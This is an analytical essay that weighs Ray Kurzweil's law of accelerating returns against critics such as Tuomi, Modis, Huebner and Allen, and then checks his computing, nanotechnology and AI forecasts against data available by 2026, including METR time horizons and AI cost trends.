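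The scheme requires estimating the probability of an accident, which is difficult for accidents that have never happened. It also requires an insurer who can pay, and no company could cover $1 trillion, let alone the extinction Joy had feared in 2000. His *Wired* article had raised the same difficulty with strict liability. Insurance might discourage many smaller disasters, but governments would still have to deal with the largest ones.

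## Scientists dispute the curves, 2002–2011

Several researchers checked whether technology was accelerating as Kurzweil said. Some disputed his data and others his extrapolations. AI researchers mostly accepted that computers would keep getting faster, but many doubted that this would make them intelligent.

### Did chips follow Moore's law?

Ilkka Tuomi, who had spent fourteen years at Nokia's research centre, argued in *The Lives and Death of Moore's Law* (2002) that the chip industry had never followed any popular version of the law. He pointed out that most people quoted a doubling every 18 months, which Moore had never claimed for the number of components. At that rate, starting from Intel's first processor in 1971, the Pentium 4 of 2000 would have had about 1.4 billion more transistors than its actual 42 million.

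The growth was also uneven. The number of transistors on Intel's processors doubled about every 22 months in the first decade, every 33 months after the 80386 appeared, and every 54 months within the Pentium families. The count then jumped, largely because Intel began putting memory on the processor chip. In 1998 one version of the Celeron had 7.5 million transistors, and another, released a couple of months later, had 19 million.

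Yet going from 2,250 transistors to 42 million takes 14.2 doublings, or one every 24.5 months over 29 years. That is almost exactly the rate Moore forecast in 1975. Tuomi's data refute the 18-month version of Moore's law, but they are consistent with exponential growth over three decades.

Prices matter more to Kurzweil's argument. Economists who study computer prices adjust them for quality by estimating what buyers pay for extra speed, memory and other features. Tuomi reported that studies up to about 1990 had found annual falls of 20 to 30 percent, which he converted into halving times of 45 and 32 months. But he mistakenly used the formula for prices that rise by those percentages. The correct halving times are 37 and 23 months.

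The mistake matters most for the 1990s. In one study Tuomi cited, desktop computer prices fell by 18 percent a year from 1976 to 1989, 34 percent a year in the next five years and 41 percent a year from 1994 to 1999. The correct halving times are 42, 20 and 16 months, but Tuomi gave about 50, 28 and 24. On these figures the fall was speeding up, as Kurzweil said, and by the end it was faster than the popular law's rate. But another economist Tuomi cited put the fall from 1995 to 2000 at only 17 percent a year, or a halving every 45 months.

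This disagreement affects the forecasts. If calculations per dollar had followed these price estimates from 2000 onwards, $1,000 would buy the computing power Kurzweil estimated for a human brain in about 2031 with a halving every 16 months, or in about 2086 with a halving every 45 months. The economist Arnold Kling, in *The Pessimist*, also saw that Tuomi's longer doubling times mattered for Kurzweil's forecasts.

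KurzweilAI's *Kurzweil debates ‘law of accelerating returns’ with Denton, Tuomi* (2003) announced a debate between the two men at a conference in September 2003. Kurzweil answered that an exponential with a longer doubling time is still an exponential, and that counting transistors ignores how much faster each one had become. In *The Singularity Is Near* he wrote that transistors per Intel chip doubled every two years, while the cost of one transistor performing one switching operation halved every 1.1 years. This is a fair reply about the shape of the trend, but it does not settle how much useful computing a buyer gets for the money, which is what the economists were trying to measure.

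Tuomi also quoted Moore's complaint that many tasks took longer on his new Pentium running Windows 95 than on his older, slower machine. Kurzweil had already answered Lanier on this point in his reply on Edge. He said that users kept demanding more elaborate functions, and that faster hardware would soon have removed the delays if they had been willing to do without them.

Tuomi's best argument was about what caused the growth. Chip makers had nearly run out of customers several times, and new products had revived demand: calculators and memory chips around 1970, the personal computer in the 1980s, and the internet in the 1990s. After 1982 the speed of Intel's processors did not rise for about three and a half years. Tuomi wrote that exponential growth "usually ends when it starts to matter". Kurzweil could reply that cheaper computing creates new uses, so the revivals in demand were part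 of his law. That had been true so far, but it depends on people continuing to find uses worth paying for.

### Who picks the milestones?

Kurzweil's wider claim, that evolution and technology have been accelerating since life began, relied on lists of major events. In *The Singularity Is Near* he plotted fifteen such lists on logarithmic scales, showing how long ago each event happened and how much time passed before the next. The points lay close to a straight line that led down to the present.

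Most of the data came from the physicist Theodore Modis. *Forecasting the Growth of Complexity and Change* (Modis, 2002) collected thirteen lists containing 302 dates, from sources such as the *Encyclopaedia Britannica* and the astronomer Carl Sagan's calendar of the universe, and grouped the dates into 28 milestones. To measure how much complexity each milestone added, Modis defined its importance as the added complexity multiplied by the time until the next milestone. If all milestones are equally important, the added complexity is inversely proportional to that time, so a milestone followed by the next after ten years adds ten times as much complexity as one followed by the next after a century.

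Modis objected that the lists Kurzweil used were weaker evidence than they looked. In *The Singularity Myth*, his review of the book, Modis (2006) explained that one list consisted of his own guesses and that he had supplied the dates for another, which had arrived without them. The other lists had influenced him in both cases. A third list came from a biology professor's class assignment on the internet. Kurzweil had then added a fifteenth list, an average of thirteen of the others, and counted all fifteen as independent.

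Even independent authors can share a bias, because they know more about recent events and find them more important. Suppose someone picks five events, from 100,000, 10,000, 1,000, 100 and 10 years ago. The gaps between them are 90,000, 9,000, 900 and 90 years. Each gap is nine-tenths of the time since the earlier event, so the points form a straight line on Kurzweil's kind of chart. Someone who picked events the same way in 1900 would have drawn the same line, ending in 1900. Lanier (2000), in *Postscript Re: Ray Kurzweil*, had already asked whether such trends were just a game of connecting arbitrarily chosen dots.

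Bias cannot explain all the crowding. Nobody thinks people invented as much in a typical Stone Age century as in the twentieth, and Kurzweil could fairly say that authors with different purposes had produced similar patterns. But the charts cannot show how fast the pace was increasing, because the authors' choices affect the slope.

Modis fitted both an exponential and an S-curve to his milestones. The S-curve fitted somewhat better, with a confidence level of 70 percent against 30 for the exponential, though he later wrote that the uncertainties were too great to take either fit seriously. On the exponential, the gaps after the last milestone, the internet in about 1995, would be 13.4 years, 6.3 years, 3 years and so on, shrinking so fast that infinitely many milestones would occur before about 2020. That is about 25 years earlier than the date Kurzweil chose for the Singularity. On the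 S-curve, the next milestone would come 38 years after the internet, and later ones would be further apart.

Modis reported in *Forecasting the Growth of Complexity and Change—An Update* that none of the milestones the exponential curve predicted for 2008, 2015 and 2018 had appeared. In *The Rise and Possible Decline of Societal Complexity*, Modis (2026) counts AI as a milestone dated 2023, ten years earlier than his own S-curve predicted, but he still expects a slowdown.

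### Telling an S-curve from an exponential

Modis's main objection was to the extrapolation. He held that every process of natural growth follows an S-curve, and that an exponential describes only its early part. Let M be the ceiling, t0 the date when growth reaches half the ceiling, and a the steepness. The S-curve and the exponential that it resembles at the start are

S-curve = M / (1 + e^(−a(t − t0)))

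exponential = M × e^(a(t − t0))

If the S-curve has reached a share p of its ceiling, the exponential is 1/(1 − p) times as high. Modis's *Why the Singularity Cannot Happen* (2012) tabulated the differences. The middle column below adds the timing for a technology that initially doubles every two years.

| Share of the ceiling reached | Years before the midpoint | How far the exponential exceeds the S-curve |
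|---|---|---|
| 1% | 13.3 | 1% |
| 10% | 6.3 | 11% |
| 25% | 3.2 | 33% |
| 50% | 0 | 100% |

A forecaster whose data are accurate to within 10 percent would see almost no difference between the curves until about six years before the midpoint. The curves are even harder to tell apart on a logarithmic chart, because a difference of 33 percent is only about an eighth of a power of ten, and Kurzweil's fitted curve for computing rises by 14 powers of ten over the twentieth century. Kurzweil printed a correlation coefficient beside his trends to show how well they fitted, but Modis pointed out that a steep line and a nearly flat one correlate perfectly, so a high coefficient does not show that a curve is the right one.

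Kurzweil expected a new paradigm to take over whenever one levelled off, but Modis answered that a series of S-curves can itself form a larger S-curve. Chemists discovered the stable elements in four waves over three centuries, and Italy built its railways in three waves. Both processes then ended, and both had obvious limits, since the numbers of stable elements and of towns to connect are finite. Kurzweil accepted that computing has a limit too, but he calculated from physics that it was very far away. Nobody can tell from the early part of a curve which of them was right about how high the limit is.

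Modis tried to estimate the ceiling anyway. He also objected to Kurzweil's claim that technology was approaching the "knee" of the exponential, where growth becomes explosive. He argued that an exponential has no knee, because it grows by the same percentage everywhere and only seems to turn upwards at a point that depends on the scale of the graph. Kevin Kelly, a founding editor of *Wired*, made a similar criticism in "The Singularity Is Always Near", an essay in his online book The Technium. Kurzweil (2006), in *Response to ‘The Singularity Is Always Near’*, replied that he was comparing the Singularity to the event horizon of a black hole, past which an outside observer has difficulty seeing, and did not mean a point of infinite growth. That answers the objection about infinity, but it makes the date a matter of judgment, since people differ in how far ahead they can foresee.

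Modis had shown that the knee was arbitrary, but he still used it to set a limit. In three past cases, he judged where growth had begun to seem explosive and found that this point fell between 3 and 28 percent of the ceiling. He concluded that if technology was at its knee, it had less than a hundredfold growth left. Supercomputers would then reach a maximum of about 10^25 calculations per second, whereas Kurzweil expected 10^50 and beyond. But the result depends on where the knee is placed. For world population, Modis put the knee at 28 percent of the ceiling if the population explosion began in 1950, but at 8 percent if it began centuries earlier.

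Forecasts from S-curves can also fail badly. In the 2012 chapter, Modis wrote that internet use had reached its ceiling at 72 percent of Americans, and that outside the United States and the European Union it would level off at 33 percent before a later wave of growth. Internet use has since far exceeded both figures. Modis showed that Kurzweil had no good statistical reason to prefer an exponential, but Modis himself could not reliably predict where growth would stop.

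### Innovations per head

Jonathan Huebner, a physicist who worked for the US Navy, claimed that innovation had been slowing for more than a century. In *A possible declining trend for worldwide innovation* (2005), he counted the 7,198 events since the Dark Ages in a published chronology of science and technology, and divided the number in each decade by world population. The curve he fitted peaks in 1873. He projected that by 2024 it would fall below the highest rate of the Dark Ages. He also calculated that by 2004 humanity had reached 85 percent of the level of technology it could ever afford to develop.

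Dividing by population accounts for most of the decline. Huebner's formula gives about 16 important events a year for every billion people in 1873 and about 6 in 2000, but the population more than quadrupled between those years. The total rose from about 21 events a year in 1873 to about 41 in 1980, then fell to about 36 in 2000. Innovation was therefore higher in 2000 than at its supposed peak, although each innovation required many more people. Even at its highest, however, the total had only doubled in about a century, while Kurzweil assumed that the rate of progress doubled every decade.

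Huebner recognised that much of the world's population lived in poor countries and had little chance to contribute to technology, so he also counted patents granted to Americans per head of the American population. He found a peak in 1916. By 1985 the rate had halved, but Bailey (2005) notes in *Creative Accounting* that it had recovered to 75 percent of the peak by 1999. This recovery does not look like an approach to a permanent limit, though changes in patent law and business habits can affect the number of patents even when inventiveness stays the same.

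Kurzweil rightly called Huebner's sample of innovations arbitrary, but his own milestone charts had the same weakness. Huebner's list included 37 separate events from space shuttle missions between 1981 and 2003, and it may have missed recent inventions whose importance was not yet clear. *A dark age of Innovation?* (2005) quotes Drexler's objection that researchers should measure what people can do, not how many innovations it took. A few good designs can make travel much faster. But someone also has to choose the measure of capability, and airliner speeds would show no recent progress.

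Huebner's count is weak evidence for an overall limit to technology. It fits better with the more modest claim that new ideas are getting harder to find. *A global decline in research productivity?* (Boeing and Hünermund, 2020) later supported that claim with evidence from firms in China and Germany. Huebner suggested that the limit might lie in the human brain, and that artificial intelligence was among the inventions that could reverse the decline. If so, his results could be right about the past without ruling out the future Kurzweil predicted.

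### From fast computers to minds

Kurzweil published *The Singularity Is Near* in September 2005. He set the Singularity at 2045, when he expected the machine intelligence created that year to be a billion times as powerful as all human intelligence in 2005. Bill Gates endorsed the book on its back cover, and the journal *Technological Forecasting and Social Change* asked five members of its editorial board to review it. Modis, one of the five, admitted that he got fed up and stopped reading around page 150, so he missed most of what Kurzweil wrote about the brain.

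Drew McDermott, an AI researcher at Yale, concentrated on that part of the argument in "Kurzweil's argument for the success of AI", his 2006 review of the book in the journal *Artificial Intelligence*. McDermott thought the mind was a kind of computation and that machines could in principle be conscious, so he did not share Searle's objections. In the 1970s he had also warned colleagues against giving parts of a program names like "understand" and then believing that those parts understood.

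McDermott concluded that Kurzweil had not shown that AI would succeed. Faster computers make it possible to run a model of the brain, and better scanners supply data for one, but someone still has to work out which details matter and what they do. No curve measured progress on that problem. His objection would apply even if computing power grew exactly as Kurzweil predicted. Ben Goertzel, an AI researcher who expected human-level machines within decades, replied in the same journal in 2007. He agreed that Kurzweil had not proved his case, but thought the possibility deserved serious attention and that engineers might get there without copying the brain.

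Paul Allen, who had co-founded Microsoft and funded a large brain research institute, and the computer scientist Mark Greaves made a similar objection in "The Singularity Isn't Near", published in *Technology Review* in October 2011. They wrote that trends like Kurzweil's may not continue, and that even if hardware kept improving, the Singularity would require software based on a deep scientific understanding of human thought. They argued that such understanding comes irregularly and gets harder to extend, because the more closely scientists study a natural system, the more special cases they find and the more complicated their theories become. Allen and Greaves called this the "complexity brake".

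They thought the brake would be especially strong in neuroscience. A computer memory contains billions of identical parts, so an engineer needs to understand only one of them, but evolution has shaped the brain's circuits individually. They also considered existing AI programs brittle, because a program that did one task well could seldom do another. They expected that people would still be wondering at the end of the century whether the Singularity was near.

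Kurzweil replied in the same magazine a week later. He complained that Allen and Greaves had cited only his 2001 essay and seemed not to have read the book. He answered the charge that his law was not a real law by comparing it to thermodynamics. Nobody can predict the path of one gas molecule, but the gas as a whole behaves predictably, and he thought the same was true of inventors and companies. The comparison is weaker than it sounds, because people, unlike molecules, confer, run short of money and pass laws, and a single decision can change what thousands of researchers do.

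He had a better answer on software. A report to the American president had described a production-planning problem that would have taken 82 years to solve in 1988 but took only about a minute in 2003. Faster processors accounted for a factor of about 1,000 in that 43-million-fold improvement, and better algorithms for a factor of about 43,000. The algorithms had doubled in speed about once a year, faster than the hardware. This disproves the idea that software never improves exponentially. But programmers in 1988 already knew how to solve planning problems correctly and only had to do it faster, while they did not yet know how to write a program that understood ordinary language at any speed.

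Kurzweil cited Watson as an example of progress in language. The IBM system had beaten two champions of the quiz show *Jeopardy!* that February after taking in some 200 million pages of text. But it also gave Toronto as an answer in the category "U.S. Cities", which was the kind of brittleness Allen and Greaves had in mind.

Kurzweil repeated his argument from the genome and lowered his estimate of the brain's design information to about 25 million bytes. That is far too little to specify every circuit separately, so the brain must repeat a limited number of patterns. This is a good objection to the claim that every circuit needs its own explanation. But both sides overestimated the role brain science would play. The complexity brake did not stop engineers from later building capable language models, and they needed neither a comprehensive theory of human thought nor Kurzweil's brain scans.

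### The engineers and the AI researchers respond

In June 2008 *IEEE Spectrum*, the magazine of the main professional society for electrical engineers, devoted a special issue to the Singularity. Its contributors disagreed, but most were sceptical. The science writer John Horgan argued that neuroscientists still did not know how patterns of electrical signals in the brain represent information, so nobody could copy a mind. The physicist Richard Jones criticised the nanotechnology that Kurzweil expected to scan the brain from inside. At that scale, moving water molecules batter every part and surfaces stick together, so tiny versions of ordinary machines would work badly. Jones's objection applies to one route to machine intelligence and to much of the medicine Kurzweil predicted, but not to the trend in computer chips.

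The economist Robin Hanson took a more favourable view in the same issue, without relying on Kurzweil's curves. Farming and then industry had each greatly shortened the time the world economy took to double, and he thought machines that could replace human workers might shorten it again, from about 15 years to weeks. This estimate has the same problem as the milestone charts, to a greater degree, because it extends a pattern from only a few cases. But Hanson gave a reason for the next jump, which is that factories can produce machine workers much faster than families can raise people.

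The magazine also asked well-known technologists when the Singularity would happen. Gordon Moore, whose observation had started much of the argument, answered "never". He said he did not know why he felt that way, but he doubted that machines would match everything evolution had given people, including the use of their hands.

AI researchers gave a more formal response. In 2008 Eric Horvitz, a Microsoft researcher who was president of the Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence (AAAI), set up a panel on the long-term future of the field, which he chaired with Bart Selman of Cornell University. Its members included Tom Mitchell, Andrew Ng and about twenty other leading researchers. They met in February 2009 at Asilomar in California, where biologists had agreed in 1975 on precautions for recombinant DNA research. The panel published an interim report in August 2009.

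The panel was generally sceptical about an intelligence explosion, a coming singularity and any large-scale loss of control over intelligent systems. Its members thought the public and futurists paid too much attention to these outcomes and too little to nearer problems, such as criminal uses of AI, threats to privacy and legal responsibility for harm caused by autonomous systems.

The panel's members nevertheless agreed that more research on how to understand and verify the behaviour of complex computer systems would be valuable, to reduce unexpected results. Some also wanted researchers to define "intelligence explosion" more precisely, distinguish the forms it might take and study how likely and how dangerous each was. These recommendations were close to what Yudkowsky and Bostrom wanted, though neither was on the panel.

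The panel also suggested telling the public that radical outcomes were unlikely and explaining why scientists were not worried about them. Its short report gave neither detailed reasons nor probabilities. Kurzweil, by contrast, had published his numbers and equations, which let Modis and others find the faults in them.

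## How the forecasts have turned out by 2026

By December 2026, the data behind Kurzweil's computing curve were about 25 years old, so readers could check his published numbers against later events. Joy's date for molecular assemblers had passed, and Kurzweil's date for a machine to pass the Turing test was three years away.

### Computing per dollar

Kurzweil's fitted curve gives about 1.1 × 10^17 calculations per second for $1,000 at the start of 2026, doubling every ten or eleven months. Epoch AI, a research group that tracks trends in computing, estimated that the average dollar spent on AI chips at the end of 2025 bought about 1.4 × 10^12 bit-operations per second. Bit-operations per second are a chip's operations per second multiplied by the number of bits in each number it handles. Chips work faster on shorter, less precise numbers, so how many calculations a dollar buys depends on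 the number format.

| Number format | Calculations per second per $1,000, end of 2025 | Shortfall against the curve | Year the curve reached this level |
|---|---|---|---|
| 32-bit | 4.4 × 10^13 | 2,520-fold | 2015 |
| 16-bit | 8.8 × 10^13 | 1,260-fold | 2016 |
| 8-bit | 1.8 × 10^14 | 630-fold | 2017 |
| 4-bit | 3.5 × 10^14 | 315-fold | 2018 |

These shortfalls are large, but the curve is so steep that they amount to a delay of 7.5 to 10.5 years. Each halving of the number of bits shortens that delay by about a year.

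The low-precision rows are closest to the cheap neural-network calculations that Kurzweil counted from 2000 onwards. He expected conventional calculations to cost at least a hundred times as much, so the target for 32-bit arithmetic is only about 10^15, and the delay is about four years. That comparison is too favourable to him, since many chips do ordinary 32-bit arithmetic much more slowly than the conversion assumes. Our World in Data's *GPU computational performance per dollar* (2025) uses the 32-bit standard and warns that AI training usually runs faster at lower precision, so judging the forecast by that chart alone is too harsh.

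Whether $1,000 now buys the computing power of a brain depends even more on the estimate of the brain's power. Kurzweil put it at 2 × 10^16 calculations per second in 2001 and at 10^16 in 2005. In *The Singularity Is Nearer* (2024), his sequel to the 2005 book, he used 10^14. At the end of 2025, $1,000 bought 1/57 of the 2001 estimate at 4-bit precision, but 3.5 times the 2024 estimate. The 2024 estimate makes the forecast for 2023 look roughly right, but computing power still fell short of Kurzweil's curve, which had $1,000 buying 10^14 calculations per second in 2016.

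The gap is also widening. Epoch AI found that performance per dollar grew by about 49 percent a year from 2023 to 2025, doubling every 1.7 years. At that rate, $1,000 will buy 2 × 10^16 calculations per second in about 2036. There was almost no growth until mid-2024, then a rapid rise as buyers switched to Nvidia's Blackwell chips. Part of the speed-up in AI has come from lower precision, which engineers cannot keep reducing for long because a number needs at least one bit. Kurzweil's own later data also show a slowdown. He wrote in 2024 that a dollar bought about 11,200 times as much computing as in 2005, whereas his curve rises about 220,000-fold between 2005 and 2023.

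His forecast for supercomputers was more accurate. Kurzweil expected them to reach the capacity of one brain by 2010, and IBM's Sequoia had a peak speed of 2 × 10^16 calculations per second in 2012. Governments could make up for slower progress per dollar by buying bigger machines.

### Faster growth at a rising price

Longer histories of computing support part of Kurzweil's case. Nordhaus extended his earlier work in *Two Centuries of Productivity Growth in Computing* (2007), and estimated that computing had improved by a factor of between 1.7 trillion and 76 trillion since people calculated by hand. He still found one major break around the Second World War. In *Superexponential long-term trends in information technology* (2011), Béla Nagy, Doyne Farmer and colleagues tested six long series on storing, transmitting and processing information. They could reject exponential growth at a constant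 rate in all six, but could not reject growth with a shrinking doubling time.

That is the best statistical support Kurzweil has received, and the researchers had not picked the data to suit his law. But a series with a single jump in its growth rate will also fail a test for steady exponential growth, and Nagy and colleagues themselves questioned whether the trends could last. Chips have since improved more slowly than the 14-month doubling on Kurzweil's curve for 2000. Epoch AI found in an earlier study that the performance per dollar of graphics processors, the chips that run most AI, doubled every 2.46 years, or every 2.07 years for those used in machine learning.

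In *Are Ideas Getting Harder to Find?* (2020), the economist Nicholas Bloom and three colleagues calculated that doubling the number of transistors on a chip took more than 18 times as many researchers as it had in the early 1970s. The rate of doubling had stayed roughly constant.

This is hard to reconcile with Kurzweil's equations, in which the growth rate is proportional to the resources people put in. An 18-fold increase in effort should have cut a two-year doubling time to about six weeks, but the extra researchers only kept the old pace going. Kurzweil could answer that the pace did continue, as he predicted, but it did so because companies kept enlarging their research budgets.

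Most of the growth in the computing power bought for AI between 2023 and 2025 came from higher spending, according to Epoch AI's data. Quarterly spending on the chips Epoch tracked rose roughly 16-fold, from about $3.8 billion at the start of 2023 to $60 billion at the end of 2025, while performance per dollar rose 2.5-fold. Buyers were therefore adding about 40 times as much computing power each quarter at the end of the period as at the start.

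### The economy

In 2001 Kurzweil said that technical progress was doubling every decade. He gave no such figure for the economy, but he expected its growth to accelerate. He wrote that productivity was reaching "the steep part of the exponential curve". As evidence he cited growth in output per hour of 1.6 percent a year until 1994, then 2.4 percent, and 5.3 percent in one quarter of 2000.

The US Bureau of Labor Statistics reported in November 2026 that output per hour in American businesses outside farming had grown by 2.1 percent in the year to the third quarter. Between 2007 and 2019 it had grown by about 1.5 percent a year. If the earlier growth rate of 2.4 percent had doubled every decade, as technical progress was supposed to, it would have reached nearly 15 percent by 2026.

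Kurzweil also argued that the boom of the 1990s was not a bubble and that future recessions would probably be shallow and short. The Nasdaq share index had already fallen by about half from its peak when he wrote this, and the total fall eventually reached more than three-quarters. The recession that began in December 2007 lasted 18 months and was the worst since the 1930s.

Kurzweil had already argued that official statistics miss improvements in quality and so understate growth by at least one percentage point a year. This may be true, but correcting the error would raise the figures for the 1990s as well as those for 2026, so it would show acceleration only if the error had grown. In 2016 the economists David Byrne, John Fernald and Marshall Reinsdorf looked for such an increase and found little evidence that it explained the slowdown. A more plausible explanation is that AI has not yet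 had time to change how most businesses work, as factories took decades to reorganise around electric motors.

An exponential trend in one technology can fail to spread to others, as happened in medicine. The cost of sequencing a human genome fell from about $95 million in 2001 to about $500 in 2022, halving every 14 months, as fast as anything Kurzweil predicted. Yet Jack Scannell and colleagues (2012) found that the number of new drugs per billion dollars of research had halved about every nine years since 1950. Cheap sequencing helped researchers choose what to test, but trials in patients remained slow and expensive. A law about computing and data is therefore a poor guide to technologies that depend on slower steps.

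### Nanotechnology

Joy thought in 2000 that the breakthrough to molecular assemblers was quite likely within twenty years. No laboratory has built one, and the nearest achievements cannot gather raw materials or copy themselves. In 2017 David Leigh's group at Manchester made a molecule with a movable arm that could assemble any of four products, but chemists had to add the right ingredients at every step. In 2018 researchers injected mice with tubes of folded DNA that opened inside tumours and released a clotting agent.

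The estimate Kurzweil gave Congress in 2003 implied that self-replicating machines would arrive between about 2015 and 2023. The closest case came in 2021, when American researchers reported that small clumps of frog cells could sweep loose cells into piles, which grew into new clumps. The process needed a dish full of loose frog cells and died out after a few rounds, so it was no threat to the living world.

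Kurzweil expected robots to scan the brain from its capillaries by about 2030, but nobody has yet shown that such a robot would work, even in an animal. Nanotechnology did reach billions of people, but as a chemical product, the fatty particles that carry some Covid-19 vaccines into cells.

### What AI can do

The record favours Kurzweil most in AI. METR, a nonprofit that tests AI systems, measures a model's time horizon, which is how long skilled humans take to do tasks that the model completes half the time. Lee (2026) reports in *Why it’s getting harder to measure AI performance* that the time horizon rose from about 30 seconds for GPT-3.5 to about 12 hours for Claude Opus 4.6, between ten and eleven doublings in less than four years.

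The doubling time has also been getting shorter. METR (2026) described a doubling about every seven months between 2019 and 2025. *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, November 2026) reported one about every 3.6 months, with public models reaching up to 27 hours. Epoch AI linked the acceleration to the arrival in 2024 of reasoning models, which train on problems with checkable answers. A single invention can speed up a trend once without making it keep accelerating, so this may not be the continually shrinking doubling time that Kurzweil claimed for computing, although it looks similar.

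The time horizons are uncertain, partly because by January 2026 METR had measured how long humans take on only five of its 31 longest tasks. *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026) reanalysed the data and found that the doubling time changed by less than 10 percent under every assumption tried. The horizons could be wrong by a factor of 2.3 in either direction, but at the current pace an error that large would shift the date at which models reach a given level by only about four months.

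A bigger uncertainty is how well test tasks represent real work. METR asked models to design new AI tests, and its staff judged none of the results useful, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026). The models were also worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments. Naam argued in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* that data from inside OpenAI and Google show far shorter horizons than METR's chart suggests, and that the gap is growing.

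He was right about the current time horizon. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) estimates that the company's agents completed 46 percent of research tasks lasting two to four hours in October 2026, which implies a horizon of a few hours rather than 27. But the same data show rapid growth. In March the agents completed 23 percent of two-to-four-hour tasks, and in October they completed 35 percent of four-to-eight-hour tasks, so the length of task they could do at a given success rate more than doubled in seven months. Naam's case for slower growth rests on the tasks that agents complete 80 percent of the time, which matter more to anyone who wants to leave agents unsupervised.

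Costs have fallen even faster than horizons have risen. In *AI is getting cheaper faster than any other transformative technology*, Roodman and Bye (2026) estimated for Epoch AI that the cost of reaching a given benchmark score falls 13-fold a year. In January 2025, a score of 75 percent on a test of PhD-level science cost about 30 cents a question. Less than 18 months later, it cost 0.04 cents. *The Price of Progress* (Gundlach, Lynch and colleagues, 2025) found a slower fall of five- to tenfold a year.

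If hardware improves by 49 percent a year, a 13-fold annual fall in price means that better algorithms, smaller models and price competition together contribute almost a ninefold gain each year. Kurzweil told Allen and Greaves in 2011 that software could improve faster than hardware, and it apparently did. The comparison with older technologies is less certain. Tom's Hardware's *The price of AI is crashing* points out that Epoch AI's series for computing stops in 2001 and that its AI costs before 2023 are extrapolations. AI companies may also be selling below cost.

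There is now some direct evidence for the feedback at the centre of Kurzweil's law. Four METR researchers spent 11 weeks at the AI company Anthropic and concluded that AI development there was running about twice as fast as in previous years, mostly because of help from AI. Mother Jones' *The AI safety community is increasingly freaked out. Should they be?* (2026) reports that Anthropic removed the most important evidence from the published version as a trade secret, so outsiders cannot check the figure. Even if the pace has doubled, an explosion would still require each improvement to make the next one easier by enough to offset the growing difficulty that Bloom and colleagues measured in chips.

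### 2029 and 2045

Kurzweil's 2024 book kept his dates of 2029 for human-level AI and 2045 for the Singularity. By some standards machines have already passed the Turing test. In an experiment by Cameron Jones and Benjamin Bergen (2025), people held five-minute typed conversations with a person and a machine at the same time, and picked OpenAI's GPT-4.5 as the human 73 percent of the time when it was instructed to play a character. In 2002 Kurzweil bet the software entrepreneur Mitchell Kapor $20,000 that a machine would pass a much harder version of the test by 2029. Its rules give each judge two hours with each candidate.

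In 1999 many AI researchers thought Kurzweil's date of 2029 was absurd, but some people now think it is cautious. Katja Grace and colleagues asked thousands of researchers when machines would outperform people at every task. The date by which they gave this a 50% chance moved from 2060 in the 2022 survey to 2047 a year later. If METR's trend continued to the end of 2028, models would have a horizon of about 2,700 hours, which is more than a year of full-time work. Tasks that need judgment or manual work could still take longer to automate.

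The date of 2045 is harder to assess because Kurzweil defined the Singularity loosely. Forecasters who expect an intelligence explosion now tend to put it before then. Mother Jones quotes Daniel Kokotajlo, who leads the forecasting group AI Futures Project, as expecting one in 2027. The magazine also says that many of the premises behind such forecasts are strongly disputed.

### A different route to AI

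Kurzweil called reverse engineering the brain the "most compelling scenario" for producing intelligent software, and expected complete maps of the human brain's neurons and connections in the 2020s. The first complete map of an animal's nervous system, published in 1986, covered a worm with 302 neurons. In 2024 scientists published a map of an adult fruit fly's brain, which has about 139,000. Judging by only these two maps, the number of neurons scientists can map has doubled about every 4.3 years. At that rate, a complete map of the human brain, which has about 86 billion neurons, would come after 2100. Kurzweil's date was much too early, though AI is speeding up the work and a human map will probably come sooner than that rate implies.

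The European Union tried to simulate the human brain through its Human Brain Project, which spent about €600 million over ten years and ended in 2023 without a working simulation. Meanwhile, engineers built language models by training large neural networks to predict text. Neuroscience loosely inspired these networks, but nobody made them by copying the brain region by region.

This is close to Kurzweil's other route, in which neural networks would read the world's literature. OpenAI trained GPT-3 on a large part of the public web and many books, and released it in 2020, about when he had expected. The forecast was remarkably good, though he wrote only a few sentences about it and several pages about brain scanning.

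Kurzweil expected engineers to rebuild the brain one region at a time, which would have required them to work out what each region did before they could copy it. Engineers can instead train a neural network without first understanding how it will work, and researchers are still trying to understand the resulting networks. Kurzweil had also reassured readers that machine intelligence would remain human because its design would derive from biology. Language models derive from human writing instead, which a defender could cite in his support, but learning to predict what people write is weaker evidence of a human-like mind than a copy of the brain's circuits would have been.

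### Why the scorecards disagree

In *How My Predictions Are Faring* (2010), Kurzweil graded 147 predictions for 2009 from *The Age of Spiritual Machines*. He marked 115 as entirely correct, 12 as essentially correct, 17 as partly correct and three as wrong. The first two groups make up the 86 percent that his admirers often quote.

Stuart Armstrong, a researcher at Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute, divided the same forecasts into 172 statements and asked volunteers to grade them. *Assessing Kurzweil: the results* (2013) reported that the statements split roughly evenly between right and wrong. When 34 volunteers graded 105 predictions for 2019, they judged more than half to be plainly false.

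Timing explains little of the difference for 2009. Kurzweil used "essentially correct" for predictions that came true a year or two late, and without them his score is still 78 percent. Most of the gap must come from how graders read the wording. For instance, he predicted in the book that computers in 2009 would commonly be embedded in clothing and jewellery. That is right if a music player clipped to a jacket counts, but wrong if the computers have to be in ordinary shirts and rings. Kurzweil tended to ask whether a technology existed and was spreading, although he had often predicted that most people would be using it.

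Easy and hard predictions also count equally toward a total. A safe forecast about portable computers adds three correct answers if it is split into three statements, while a bold forecast about talking machines may count only once. Armstrong reasonably thought that getting about half right was good for a ten-year forecast, but nobody had graded a rival forecaster on the same questions.

The predictions for 2019 did worse, largely because Kurzweil assumed people would change their habits as fast as the hardware improved. He expected keyboards to be rare, paper books to be little used and most roads to have automated driving systems. Some of the failed predictions were only a few years early. He said people would be forming relationships with automated personalities, which was rare in 2019 and common by 2026. He also predicted a translating telephone for 2010, and Google released an experimental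 version in January 2011. Other forecasts remain far off. In his 2001 essay, he predicted that by 2010 glasses and contact lenses would project images onto the retina and computers would disappear as separate objects.

### Becker's critique

The science writer Adam Becker attacked the whole outlook in *More Everything Forever* (2025). He argued that exponential trends always end, and that Moore's law lasted as long as it did because people in the chip industry chose to keep it going. He also thought the Singularity appealed to its believers as an escape from death. Kurzweil has spoken openly of hoping to avoid death, and he has built a chatbot from his late father's writings.

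The point about death explains the belief but doesn't refute it, because a forecast can be right even if the forecaster badly wants it to be. The best reply to the other objections is that when a trend ends matters more than the fact that it ends. Kurzweil accepted that computing had limits and claimed only that machines would match people before reaching them. His hardware curve has already failed, but AI has kept advancing through better algorithms and larger budgets. Even if AI stops improving in 2030, it could by then have reached human level in most intellectual work.

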